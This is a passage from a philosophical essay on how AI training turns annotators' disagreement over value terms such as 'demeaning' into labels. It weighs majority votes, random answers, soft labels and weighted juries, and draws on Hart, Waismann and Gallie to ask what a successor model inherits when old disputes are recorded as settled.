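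The worry that one model nudges millions of users in the same direction is instead about consequences. It matters more if people trust the advice, and *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) cites research in which people judged models' moral advice trustworthy, perhaps even more than ethicists' advice. Evidence on whether different models give similar advice is mixed. Unlike STAR, a study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, cited in *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. Even if low agreement is more typical, people who consult only the same model may all hear the same view.

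Random answers would restore variety across users, but they would contradict more of them. Suppose a million people ask about the manager's message, and their opinions also split 60/40 in favor of yes. A model that always says yes contradicts 400,000 of them. A model that randomly says yes 60% of the time contradicts, on average, 240,000 people on each side, or 480,000 in total.

Those users also would not learn that another answer had been likely. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) objects to distributional pluralism mainly because the model states one position with full confidence in each conversation and leaves out the others. Giving both answers, or giving a verdict and reporting how people split, would reduce the pressure towards one view without hiding the disagreement. Taubenfeld and colleagues, who raised the worry about uniform advice, describe their comparison with people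 as a diagnostic and do not recommend that assistants sample their advice from the distribution of human answers.

### Fairness to the person judged

Suppose two managers send the same message in the same circumstances, and their company reprimands any manager the model labels at fault. If the model picks each answer at random, in the same proportions as human answers, there is a 48% chance that the company will reprimand only one of the two managers. This violates the principle that like cases should be treated alike, which *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) connects with Aristotle's view of justice as consistency.

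The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to what he called checkerboard statutes, which settle a moral dispute by treating people differently on arbitrary grounds. A checkerboard rule for the company might punish the message on odd dates and allow it on even ones. Dworkin accepted that a divided society may have to compromise over which scheme of justice to adopt, but he thought the scheme itself should be coherent. He argued that lawmakers should try to make the whole body of law morally coherent, a principle Marmor (2004) examines critically in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?* Westmoreland argues in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies* that other principles also condemn such unequal treatment, so the objection does not depend on Dworkin's.

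Lotteries can be fair, and *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that fairness sometimes requires chance when several people have claims to something scarce. But acquittals are not scarce, so the company can treat both managers the same way. The paper also points out that human judges often disagree about the same case and with their own past decisions, but this is hardly a reason to build more inconsistency into a model.

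Even scarcity may not justify deciding punishment by lottery. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) discusses computer scientist Cynthia Dwork's example of ten offenders and five prison beds. People apparently reject choosing at random who goes to prison, but accept a judge hearing the cases in random order and imprisoning the first five.

But consistency does not favour the majority's answer, because the company would be equally consistent if it cleared both managers. Gold labels do not guarantee consistency either. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that majority voting on subjective questions can produce labels that conflict with each other. If a separate panel of five people judges each manager's message, and the population splits 60/40, the two gold labels will differ about 43% of the time, almost as often as two random answers would.

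### A fact, a matter of taste and a moral dilemma

Mirroring people also means repeating their mistakes. Using a 2022 survey of American adults, Wagner and Abend imagine a model that, when asked whether the Earth is flat, says "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% of the time and "not sure" otherwise. It would confidently assert a falsehood in one conversation in ten. They prefer a single reply that reports what most people believe, mentions the scientific evidence and adds that a minority disagrees. Declining to answer would wrongly suggest that the question is open.

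Sorensen and colleagues intend Overton pluralism for questions without an established correct answer, so it would not require a model to present the case for a flat Earth. But they count an answer as reasonable if it has either evidence or popular support. On a less settled factual question, a common mistake could therefore count as reasonable unless developers added further restrictions.

Wagner and Abend also criticise Baan and colleagues for treating the share of annotators who choose a label as the probability that it is correct. This is a serious problem if the annotators are guessing at a fact. It is less clearly a problem for a label like "demeaning", where people's considered judgments may be part of what makes an answer correct. Even then, some annotators choose a label because they weren't paying attention, and a model that answered at random in proportion to the votes would reproduce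 those mistakes too.

Random answers are easier to defend on matters of taste. Suppose many café owners ask a model to choose between two names, and 60% of people prefer the first. A model that always recommends the favourite may leave many cafés with the same name. Varying the answer treats nobody unfairly, and an owner who dislikes the suggestion can ask again. Sorensen and colleagues think distributional pluralism may help in creative work and in simulating a population, but not in settings such as customer support, where a company needs to control the model's behaviour. If an owner has described her own taste, a steerable model that follows her description would serve her better than one that picks the favourite or answers at random.

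Suppose a woman asks whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes, and people split 60/40 on the question. If the model picked its answer at random, chance would influence where he lives. If she still has time to think, setting out the reasonable answers would help her more. Russo and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who seek moral advice can benefit from diverse viewpoints, especially in ambiguous situations. If she already knows both sides and wants a recommendation, the model can give one and report the split.

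Declining would make sense if she could ask someone who knows her father well. But declining favors the outcome the 40% prefer, because he stays at home unless she acts.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that longer chatbot replies often include several perspectives already. Training may not reliably reinforce this, since Sorensen and colleagues note that people tend to prefer assertive answers. On ELEPHANT, a benchmark described in *Recognition Without Authorization*, models tended to affirm both sides of moral conflicts. This can look open-minded, but if the woman and her brother ask separately and the model tells each of them that they are right, neither learns that people disagree.

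Some users want the same answer each time, which is a reason against random answers. A model can still tell users about the disagreement, because it can report the same 60/40 split in every conversation.

### Choosing whose views count

Majority voting and sampling answers in proportion to the annotators' split both give every annotator equal weight, which can leave the people most affected with little influence. Suppose a manager sends a message to a disabled colleague, and ten of the 100 annotators who judge it are disabled. Nine of those ten call the message demeaning, but only 20 of the other 90 do. The majority vote makes the gold label "not demeaning", and a model that mirrors the overall split gives that answer 71% of the time.

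In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms them, because they bear the harm and often have the most relevant experience. They built a system to predict when those members would disagree with the majority. One part identifies the groups a post targets. Another uses individual annotators' demographic details and their answers to questions about life online to predict how they would rate the post's offensiveness from 0 to 4.

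Together, the two parts predicted the average rating from annotators in the targeted group with a mean error of 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a baseline that ignored who the annotators were. On 100 posts checked by hand, the system named the right groups exactly 58% of the time and at least partly 81% of the time. These figures do not show how often it would correctly detect a conflict between the group and the majority.

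Fleisig and colleagues suggest using their model's predictions to flag possible mislabelling or to send posts to human moderators. They warn against using them to replace annotators from the targeted group, whose members also disagree with each other. The approach is harder to apply when a post sets two groups against each other, because both may be targets.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose views count by allotting seats on a jury according to characteristics such as gender or race. The system predicts how each annotator in the dataset would judge a new case, draws many juries that fit the allocation and combines their verdicts. Repeated draws make the result much steadier than a single random answer. In the example of the disabled colleague, reserving half the seats for disabled annotators would reverse the gold label, because "demeaning"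 would get about 56% of the vote, the average of 90% and 22%.

When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original dataset implied. Their choice of jurors changed 14% of the classifications, but this doesn't show that the new classifications were better.

A moderator could also choose jurors to get a preferred verdict. Fleisig and colleagues raise a similar concern about confirmation bias, which is one reason their system identifies the targeted group automatically. Gordon and colleagues argue that any classifier on a contested question represents some people more than others, and that developers should make this choice openly. Their system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so critics can see how much the verdict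 depends on who is on the jury.

Developers must also decide how to combine the jurors' views. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas in which u is the value each juror places on an outcome, and α controls how much weight the worst-off jurors get:

overall value = [average of u^(1 − α)]^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

At α = 0, this is the ordinary average, and as α rises it approaches the value for the worst-off juror. (The case α = 1 needs a separate formula.) Suppose removing a post is worth 0.9 to each of ten targeted people and 0.5 to each of 90 others, while leaving it up is worth 0.2 to each targeted person and 0.6 to each of the others. The ordinary average is higher for leaving it up (0.56) than for removing it (0.54). At α = 2, the value is higher for removing it (0.52) than for leaving it up (0.50). The calculation assumes that 0.9 means the same to everyone, which may not be true.

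### Acting on a split and recording it

Courts also have to act when their members disagree. They issue one binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions for accountability and use in later legal reasoning. Xu and colleagues suggest that AI systems should do something similar when a situation requires a single decision. The company could reprimand both managers or clear both, while keeping a record of the 60/40 vote and the annotators' reasons.

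The objections to random answers do not apply to this record. Keeping the votes is fair to both managers because they get the same verdict. It is accurate to record that 10% of survey respondents called the Earth flat, even though a model would be wrong to say so itself. If the annotators do not represent the people affected, the company needs to know who gave which answer to correct the imbalance. For the message to the disabled colleague, the soft label of 0.29 would not have been enough to work out the alternative jury's vote. Users who want consistent answers can still get them, since the record does not make the model's replies vary.

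The company can keep the votes without first deciding how its model should answer, because it can turn them into a gold label at any time.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping detailed records is more expensive, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that detailed personal information could make annotators identifiable. Members of a group that their country persecutes may not be safe if they identify themselves at all.

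Collecting less information can reduce the risk. Fleisig and colleagues predicted individual ratings with an error of 0.79 from three facts about annotators: their race, the social media they used and whether they considered toxic posts a problem. Using the annotators' full demographic details gave the same error. Race is still sensitive information, but a project that collected only these three facts would not need to ask about sexual orientation or gender identity.

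## Extending a value term that people split over

If the company keeps its 60/40 vote on the manager's message, it can decide later what to do about the disagreement. But a successor has to apply "demeaning" to cases nobody has voted on, such as the translation service that simplifies its text. The majority thinks treating a competent adult as less able is enough to be demeaning (the treatment reading), while the minority requires a wish to belittle (the intent reading). Whether the successor can get the translation service right depends partly on whether the meaning of "demeaning" already settles that case.

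### Whether a new case already has an answer

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagines a legal rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word needs a settled core of standard cases. The debatable cases around this core, which he called the penumbra, share some features with the standard cases and lack others. Neither the meaning of the word nor the facts are enough to resolve them, so whoever applies the rule has to make a choice and take responsibility for it.

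Hart did not think the choice had to be arbitrary. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, he explains that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are unsettled in unforeseen cases. When they banned cars from the park, they decided that peace and quiet was worth the loss of cars, but not whether it was also worth disappointing a child with an electric toy car. When the child turns up, someone can weigh the two interests and make the rule's aim more definite.

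The chapter also discusses learning from examples, which is closer to a successor's position. A boy sees his father take off his hat on entering a church and has to work out which parts of the performance to copy, including whether it matters which hand his father used or where he put the hat. He relies on what he knows about what adults consider important. The label "demeaning: yes" similarly does not show which features of the manager's message mattered.

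Two critics disagreed with Hart about how much is settled. One of them, Lon Fuller, asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck in the park as a war memorial. According to Schauer in the *New York University Law Review*, Fuller took Hart to believe that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes the core of a rule. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but the rule's purpose may not cover it. If Fuller is right, even a unanimous vote on past cases does not guarantee the answer to a new case that looks the same.

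Ronald Dworkin thought judges had less freedom than Hart claimed, because legal standards still bind them in hard cases. Shiner argues that Hart's language and metaphors opened the way to this critique. If value terms work as Dworkin thought law does, the question about the translation service may have a correct answer that nobody has found yet. A majority vote on the manager's message would be some evidence about that answer, but it would not show that people had already settled the question.

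The philosopher Friedrich Waismann raised a related problem in 1945, which *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains with long extracts from his work. A term has open texture if there could be a case in which neither people's use of the term so far nor the facts determine whether it applies. For example, if an animal you were sure was a cat grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, it might be unclear whether it was still a cat. Open texture differs from vagueness, as in "pink", which people use in a fluctuating way and could fix by agreeing on a boundary. People use "gold" consistently, but they still wouldn't know whether to apply it to a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and gave off a new kind of radiation.

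Shapiro and Roberts point out that some words depend on assumptions that nobody needed to question. They use the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of "mother". Adoption and step-parents aside, people could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and brought it up. Once technology separated these roles, past use of the word could not show which one made someone the real mother. People can respond by deciding the new cases, by letting the word have several senses, or by inventing terms such as "biological mother".

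"Demeaning" may rest on a similar assumption. A person who simplifies their speech for a foreigner has some attitude towards that foreigner, whether kind or contemptuous. Translation software can simplify a text without any such attitude, so it separates treatment from intention more completely than most human conduct does. Applying Waismann's idea to "demeaning" extends it beyond his claim about most empirical concepts, because the word is partly evaluative. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) also describes open texture as a feature of empirical terms.

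### Terms that people keep contesting

Hart and Waismann explain why people might hesitate over a new case. They say less about people who disagree without hesitating, such as the supporters of the treatment and intent readings. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some disputes over a word are endless but reasonable.

He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. The champion is the team that plays best, but each team's supporters judge that by the quality their own team cultivates. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone may accept it as the effective champion. Supporters of the other teams still do not accept that it plays best, and they keep trying to win people over. Like the title that goes with the largest following, a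 gold label correctly records which view had the most support, although people were arguing about which view was right.

Gallie lists seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. The concept expresses approval of some kind of achievement.
2. That achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts differently.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
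5. Each side knows that others contest its use and understands something of their criteria.
6. All sides trace their use back to an original example whose authority they accept.
7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop what was valuable in the example.

The last two conditions are meant to distinguish a real contest from a confusion in which people use one word for two things. If the 60 and the 40 merely have different ideas in mind, they could use two words and stop arguing.

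"Fair" meets these conditions better than "demeaning" does. Gallie himself discusses social justice, which he thinks people describe in two main ways. It means either that people get what they have earned or that everyone who cooperates gets what they need for a worthwhile life. "Demeaning" expresses disapproval, and it has no obvious original example that both sides accept as an authority. Respect is a more plausible candidate, and we could treat "demeaning" as marking a failure of respect, but that would extend Gallie's account.

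For the translation service, Gallie's view implies that no general principle will show which reading is best, although people can still have good reasons for the one they hold. He also claims that a person's proper use of a contested term in one situation does not reliably show how that person will use it next. A successor could therefore reconstruct both readings from past votes and still extend them to the translation service differently than the people who hold them would. When considering the service, those people might discover that they care about something they had never put into words.

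### The argument and its weak points

The worry about a successor that inherits one answer can be set out in four premises:

1. A successor learns a value term largely from recorded judgments.
2. On cases that divided people, those records show one answer.
3. The successor has no other adequate record of the split.
4. New cases turn on the points that divided people.

The conclusion is that the successor will treat as settled what people had not settled.

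Premise 1 leaves out ordinary human writing. A language model learns from uses of "demeaning" in novels, complaints and arguments before it is trained on labelled examples, and much of that writing comes from people who disagree. The model may retain some of that disagreement, which would help explain why base models came closer to people's answers than instruction-tuned ones on the most divided questions in SimBench.

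But human writing is a poor measure of how many people hold each opinion, because people who write about demeaning remarks are mostly those who care about them. Later training also strongly affects a model's verdicts, whatever its earlier training text contained. And if earlier models wrote much of a successor's training text, that text would contain less of the original argument. The premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about the verdicts a successor gives than about everything it has learned. The experiments on instruction tuning support that narrower claim for surveys and random draws, but applying it to value terms is an inference.

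Premise 2 is false wherever developers keep the individual votes, but it is well supported as a description of common practice, since developers usually combine annotators' answers by majority vote. The premise would hold even more often if models wrote the labels, because a single model usually gives the same answer every time on a divided case. Future developers could change this practice by keeping more than one answer.

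The two alternatives to Premise 3 are stated splits and new votes. Stated splits are too coarse to replace the lost votes. A successor's estimate would also come from training on the record it inherited, so it could repeat any errors in that record.

Asking people is a much better answer. If a population splits 60/40 on the translation service, five people chosen at random will disagree with each other about 91% of the time, so the successor can usually learn that the case is divided without an inherited record. But it cannot put every case to five people, so it needs to know when to ask. Suppose it meets 10,000 new cases, of which 1,000 divide people 60/40, and it checks 100 at random. It will check about ten divided cases and find disagreement on about nine. That is enough to learn that divided cases are common, but not which of the other 9,900 cases are divided.

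The premise therefore fails for the cases on which a successor consults people, and may hold for the rest. The number of cases on which it consults them depends on design and cost. People's answers could also change after years of advice from models that all favour one reading.

**Premise 4** has the least evidence behind it. Both readings may decide most new cases in the same way. An insult meant to humiliate a colleague is demeaning on either reading, and Hart thought general words would be useless without many such plain cases. But new cases could still divide people, because new technology can separate features that used to occur together, as it did with motherhood and may do with translation. Divided cases could also have more influence than their number suggests, since people rarely ask for a ruling on a clear one. Both points are plausible, but no measurement shows what share of a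 successor's new cases would depend on an old dispute.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that a model trained on one answer will be confident about new cases, when it might be unsure. Collapse in present models supports this assumption, but a constant answer may not reflect a firm view of the case, since new instructions can change it. The conclusion is a forecast, because the experiments so far compare existing models with people and do not follow a value term from one generation of models to the next.

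### One record and two readings

An example shows how much can go wrong if the premises hold. Suppose the company has 100 recorded cases. In 90 of them, someone either treats a competent adult as less able and wishes to belittle them, or does neither, so everyone agrees. In the other ten, someone treats a competent adult as less able but means well. The 60% of the population with the treatment reading call these ten cases demeaning, and the 40% with the intent reading do not.

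With a large panel, the majority vote follows the treatment reading in all ten. The record now fits that reading perfectly and contradicts the intent reading ten times. Imagine a successor that starts with even odds between the two readings and assumes that each label has a 5% chance of being wrong. Each divided case multiplies the odds in favour of the treatment reading by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. After ten cases:

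odds for the treatment reading = 19^10 ≈ 6 trillion to 1

A single divided case would have raised the odds to 19 to 1. The successor predicts that about 95% of judgments on the translation service will be "demeaning", allowing for its 5% error rate, but the true figure is 60%.

Ordinary tests would hardly reveal the problem. The successor agrees with the gold label on all 100 cases. Its agreement with individual people averages 96%, because it agrees with everyone on the 90 clear cases and with 60% of people on the ten where the two readings differ. For someone with the intent reading, it is wrong on all ten.

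With only five annotators per case, the gold labels would be more mixed, with about seven of the ten following the treatment reading and three the intent reading. The successor in the example would still be almost certain of the treatment reading. It treats the three intent labels as mistakes, and after they cancel three of the seven, the odds are 19^4, or about 130,000 to 1. A simpler learner that only counted labels in similar cases would estimate 70%, which is much closer to the truth. The near-certainty therefore comes from combining majority labels with the assumption that one reading is correct and any label that departs from it is an error.

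### When a soft label carries over

Suppose the company had stored soft labels instead, with 0.6 for each of the ten divided cases. If the successor recognises that the translation service resembles them, it can predict 60% and be right. But it can rely on that prediction only if the cause of the old splits is also present in the new case.

A second new case shows why the cause matters. A manager who wants to humiliate a colleague gives her the hardest project in the department and hopes she will fail in public. He treats her as fully able but wishes to belittle her. If a wish to belittle is enough for people with the intent reading, they will call this demeaning. People with the treatment reading will not, so the majority now rejects the label. The table shows what the old soft labels imply for the two new cases, depending on what produced those labels.

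| Source of the old 60/40 splits | Translation service | Ill-meant project |
|---|---|---|
| Stable readings: 60% treatment, 40% intent | 60% yes | 40% yes |
| Each person is unsure about well-meant condescension | About 60% yes, if they remain unsure | Cannot be predicted |
| Different people object to each message for different reasons | Cannot be predicted | Cannot be predicted |

A successor that copied the soft label would predict 60% for both cases. This would be wrong for the project even if the readings were stable, because the groups swap answers between the cases. The successor would need to have learned what each group objects to in order to predict 40%.

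If people are unsure, the 0.6 may carry over to a similar case, but only while the cause of their uncertainty remains. More information about the translation service could lead nearly everyone to the same answer. If each old split had its own cause, ten soft labels of 0.6 don't help predict the split on an eleventh case. Of the three sources, only stable readings give the successor a reason to expect a particular split on a new combination of features.

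The soft labels are identical in all three situations, so the company would need linked and repeated votes to tell the situations apart. Written reasons would help with the ill-meant project, because none of the 100 recorded cases involves a wish to belittle without condescending treatment.

### Majorities that form a view nobody holds

In the example so far, the majority labels match a reading that 60% of people hold. With three or more readings, they may match nobody's. Suppose people judge three habits at work: simplifying a colleague's text without being asked, praising an adult for an easy task, and finishing a colleague's sentences. Three groups of equal size each object to a different two.

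| | Case 1: simplifying the text | Case 2: praising an easy task | Case 3: finishing sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Demeaning | Demeaning | Acceptable |
| Group B | Acceptable | Demeaning | Demeaning |
| Group C | Demeaning | Acceptable | Demeaning |
| Majority | Demeaning | Demeaning | Demeaning |

Two thirds of people object to each of the three habits, so all three get the gold label "demeaning", even though every person thinks one of them is acceptable. A successor that fits a rule to these labels will learn a stricter meaning of "demeaning" than anyone holds.

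Soft labels do not solve this either. Each case gets a label of 0.67, so a model that draws its three answers independently will call all three cases demeaning 30% of the time. It will call exactly two demeaning, as every person does, only 44% of the time, so 56% of its sets of answers will match no person's.

The majority's three answers are unpopular as a set, but they do not contradict each other. A contradiction appears if the company also asks whether at least one of the three habits is acceptable, because everyone says yes while a majority rejects each habit. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) describes this problem, known as the doctrinal paradox or discursive dilemma. Majority votes on connected questions can be inconsistent even when every voter is consistent.

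Procedures other than majority voting have the same problem. List and Pettit (2002) proved that, when questions are connected in certain ways, no procedure that meets a few modest conditions can always turn consistent individual judgments into consistent collective ones. Two of those conditions are that the procedure treats all people alike, and that the collective answer to each question depends only on people's answers to that question, in the same way for every question. A project that votes on one case at a time and uses the same threshold throughout is trying to meet both.

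The theorem covers every combination of views that people might have, but *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that some combinations avoid the paradox. It does not arise if we can arrange people in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no.

People who differ only in how strict they are fit this pattern. If the strictest group objects to all three habits, a middle group to the first two and the most lenient group to the first alone, the majority objects to the first two, which is the middle group's view. The three groups in the table cannot be arranged in a line this way. Group B alone accepts case 1, group C alone accepts case 2 and group A alone accepts case 3, so each would have to be at an end of the line, but a line has only two ends.

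Voting case by case is also safe when a population has only two readings, since the larger group wins every vote on which they differ. Before trusting a set of gold labels, a company could therefore check whether the combined answers match any one annotator's, provided it has kept each person's answers together. If no one matches, it could choose one whole reading instead of voting on each case. The successor would then inherit a view that some people hold, although other people's views would still be left out.

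### Written principles and open cases

Developers also give models written principles, which could in theory tell a successor that a term is contested. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic gives words such as "good" and "ethical" their ordinary meaning unless it specifies otherwise. Where moral traditions disagree, it wants Claude to emphasise the strands that favour cooperation, compromise and arrangements that many people can accept. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to describe the significant views fairly when a question has several perspectives.

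Neither approach decides whether the simplified translations are demeaning. The 60 and the 40 disagree about the word's ordinary meaning. Compromise is more useful for deciding what to do, since the service could ask readers which version they want. But it does not tell a successor how far the word extends, and describing both views fairly requires knowing that there are two. Rules of interpretation would not remove the difficulty because, as Hart points out, they also consist of general words that need interpreting.

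Hart describes a judge who does not notice, or pretends not to notice, that a rule leaves a choice open. Asked whether an aeroplane counts as a stolen vehicle, the judge picks out some features of a standard car, namely that it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself. If the judge then treats these features as the definition of a vehicle for every purpose, an electric toy car large enough to ride in is a vehicle, while a bicycle and an aeroplane are not. Hart objects that the judge decides future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what will be at stake in them.

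Some current models make a similar mistake with annotation guidelines. DeepSeek-R1 often assumed that every annotator would apply them the same way, and most of the models that labelled Bengali comments overused the default labels. Annotation guidelines are narrower than a constitution, and the people who write them usually want one label per item, so these results do not show how models would apply broad principles to open cases, though they are a reason to test it.

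A test could pair a case that a principle plainly settles with one where people who accept the principle disagree about what it requires. A model that distinguished the two would answer the first firmly and report the disagreement on the second. Rewording the principle would show whether a firm answer depends on the principle's meaning or its phrasing.

### Moral improvement or a by-product of training

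People sometimes settle moral disputes, and a successor shouldn't preserve every old disagreement. Suppose one generation splits 60/40 over whether caning schoolchildren is cruel, and 95% of a later generation calls it cruel. Many of us would see that as progress. Why is it not also progress if a successor moves from 60% to 95% on the translation service?

One difference is what caused the change. Gallie explains how a person can change sides for good reasons even though no argument will convince everybody. In his example, a wavering supporter of one skittles team sees an outstanding performance by another, realises that it brings out something he had always valued in the game, and changes sides. The performance also slightly shakes firmer supporters of his old team, and supporters of more distant teams at least take notice. It counts as a reason because even the people it does not convert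 can recognise its force.

If people changed their minds about caning after learning how it affected children, and those who still defended it had to take that evidence seriously, the new agreement is arguably an improvement. In the worked example, the successor became certain only because the treatment reading won ten votes. If 60% of the population had held the intent reading, the same calculation would have given odds of 6 trillion to 1 in favor of that reading.

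Developers could test this by training two successors on the same cases, with labels from two panels that had the same facts and arguments but opposite majorities. If the successors become equally confident in their own panels' readings, their confidence comes from the votes. The experiment would not show whether the treatment reading is right, since a successor could still be correct by luck. Human agreement may fail a similar test, because people also adopt views from those around them without weighing the reasons.

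There are also good reasons to settle a term for practical purposes. Hart thought every legal system must balance the need for rules that people can apply without official help against the need to leave some issues open until they arise. A company may need to decide this week whether its service should simplify text. If it bans the practice, it should record the ban as a decision about the service, with the date and grounds. Otherwise, a successor might take the ban as evidence that everyone found the practice demeaning.

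To tell improvement from a by-product, someone would have to compare people's votes with models' answers over time. The table lists four patterns and the most likely explanation for each.

| Pattern in the record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People still split 60/40, but models' answers have become uniform | By-product of training |
| The same people change their votes and give reasons that their opponents take seriously | Possible improvement |
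| The votes change when the company replaces its annotators or rewrites the question | Different panel or different question |
| The votes change mainly among people who take advice from the model | Influence of the model |

A company could recognise these patterns only if it kept dated votes with an anonymous identifier for each person, their reasons, and the exact wording of the case and guidelines. It would also have to record which labels came from models and whether annotators had asked a model for advice. These last two details matter more as models produce more of the labels. Once model labels are mixed with human ones, a rise from 60% to 95% could mean that people changed their minds or that models replaced them.

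The early votes would remain useful even if a dispute ended in real agreement. Gallie thought that rival uses of a contested term are permanently valuable as criticism of one's own use, though he accepted that the drawbacks of keeping a contest alive can be too great. A successor does not have to keep the contest over "demeaning" alive by giving both answers, but it needs a record of the objections of the 40. When a new case makes the treatment reading look wrong, that record would show that people had a serious alternative.
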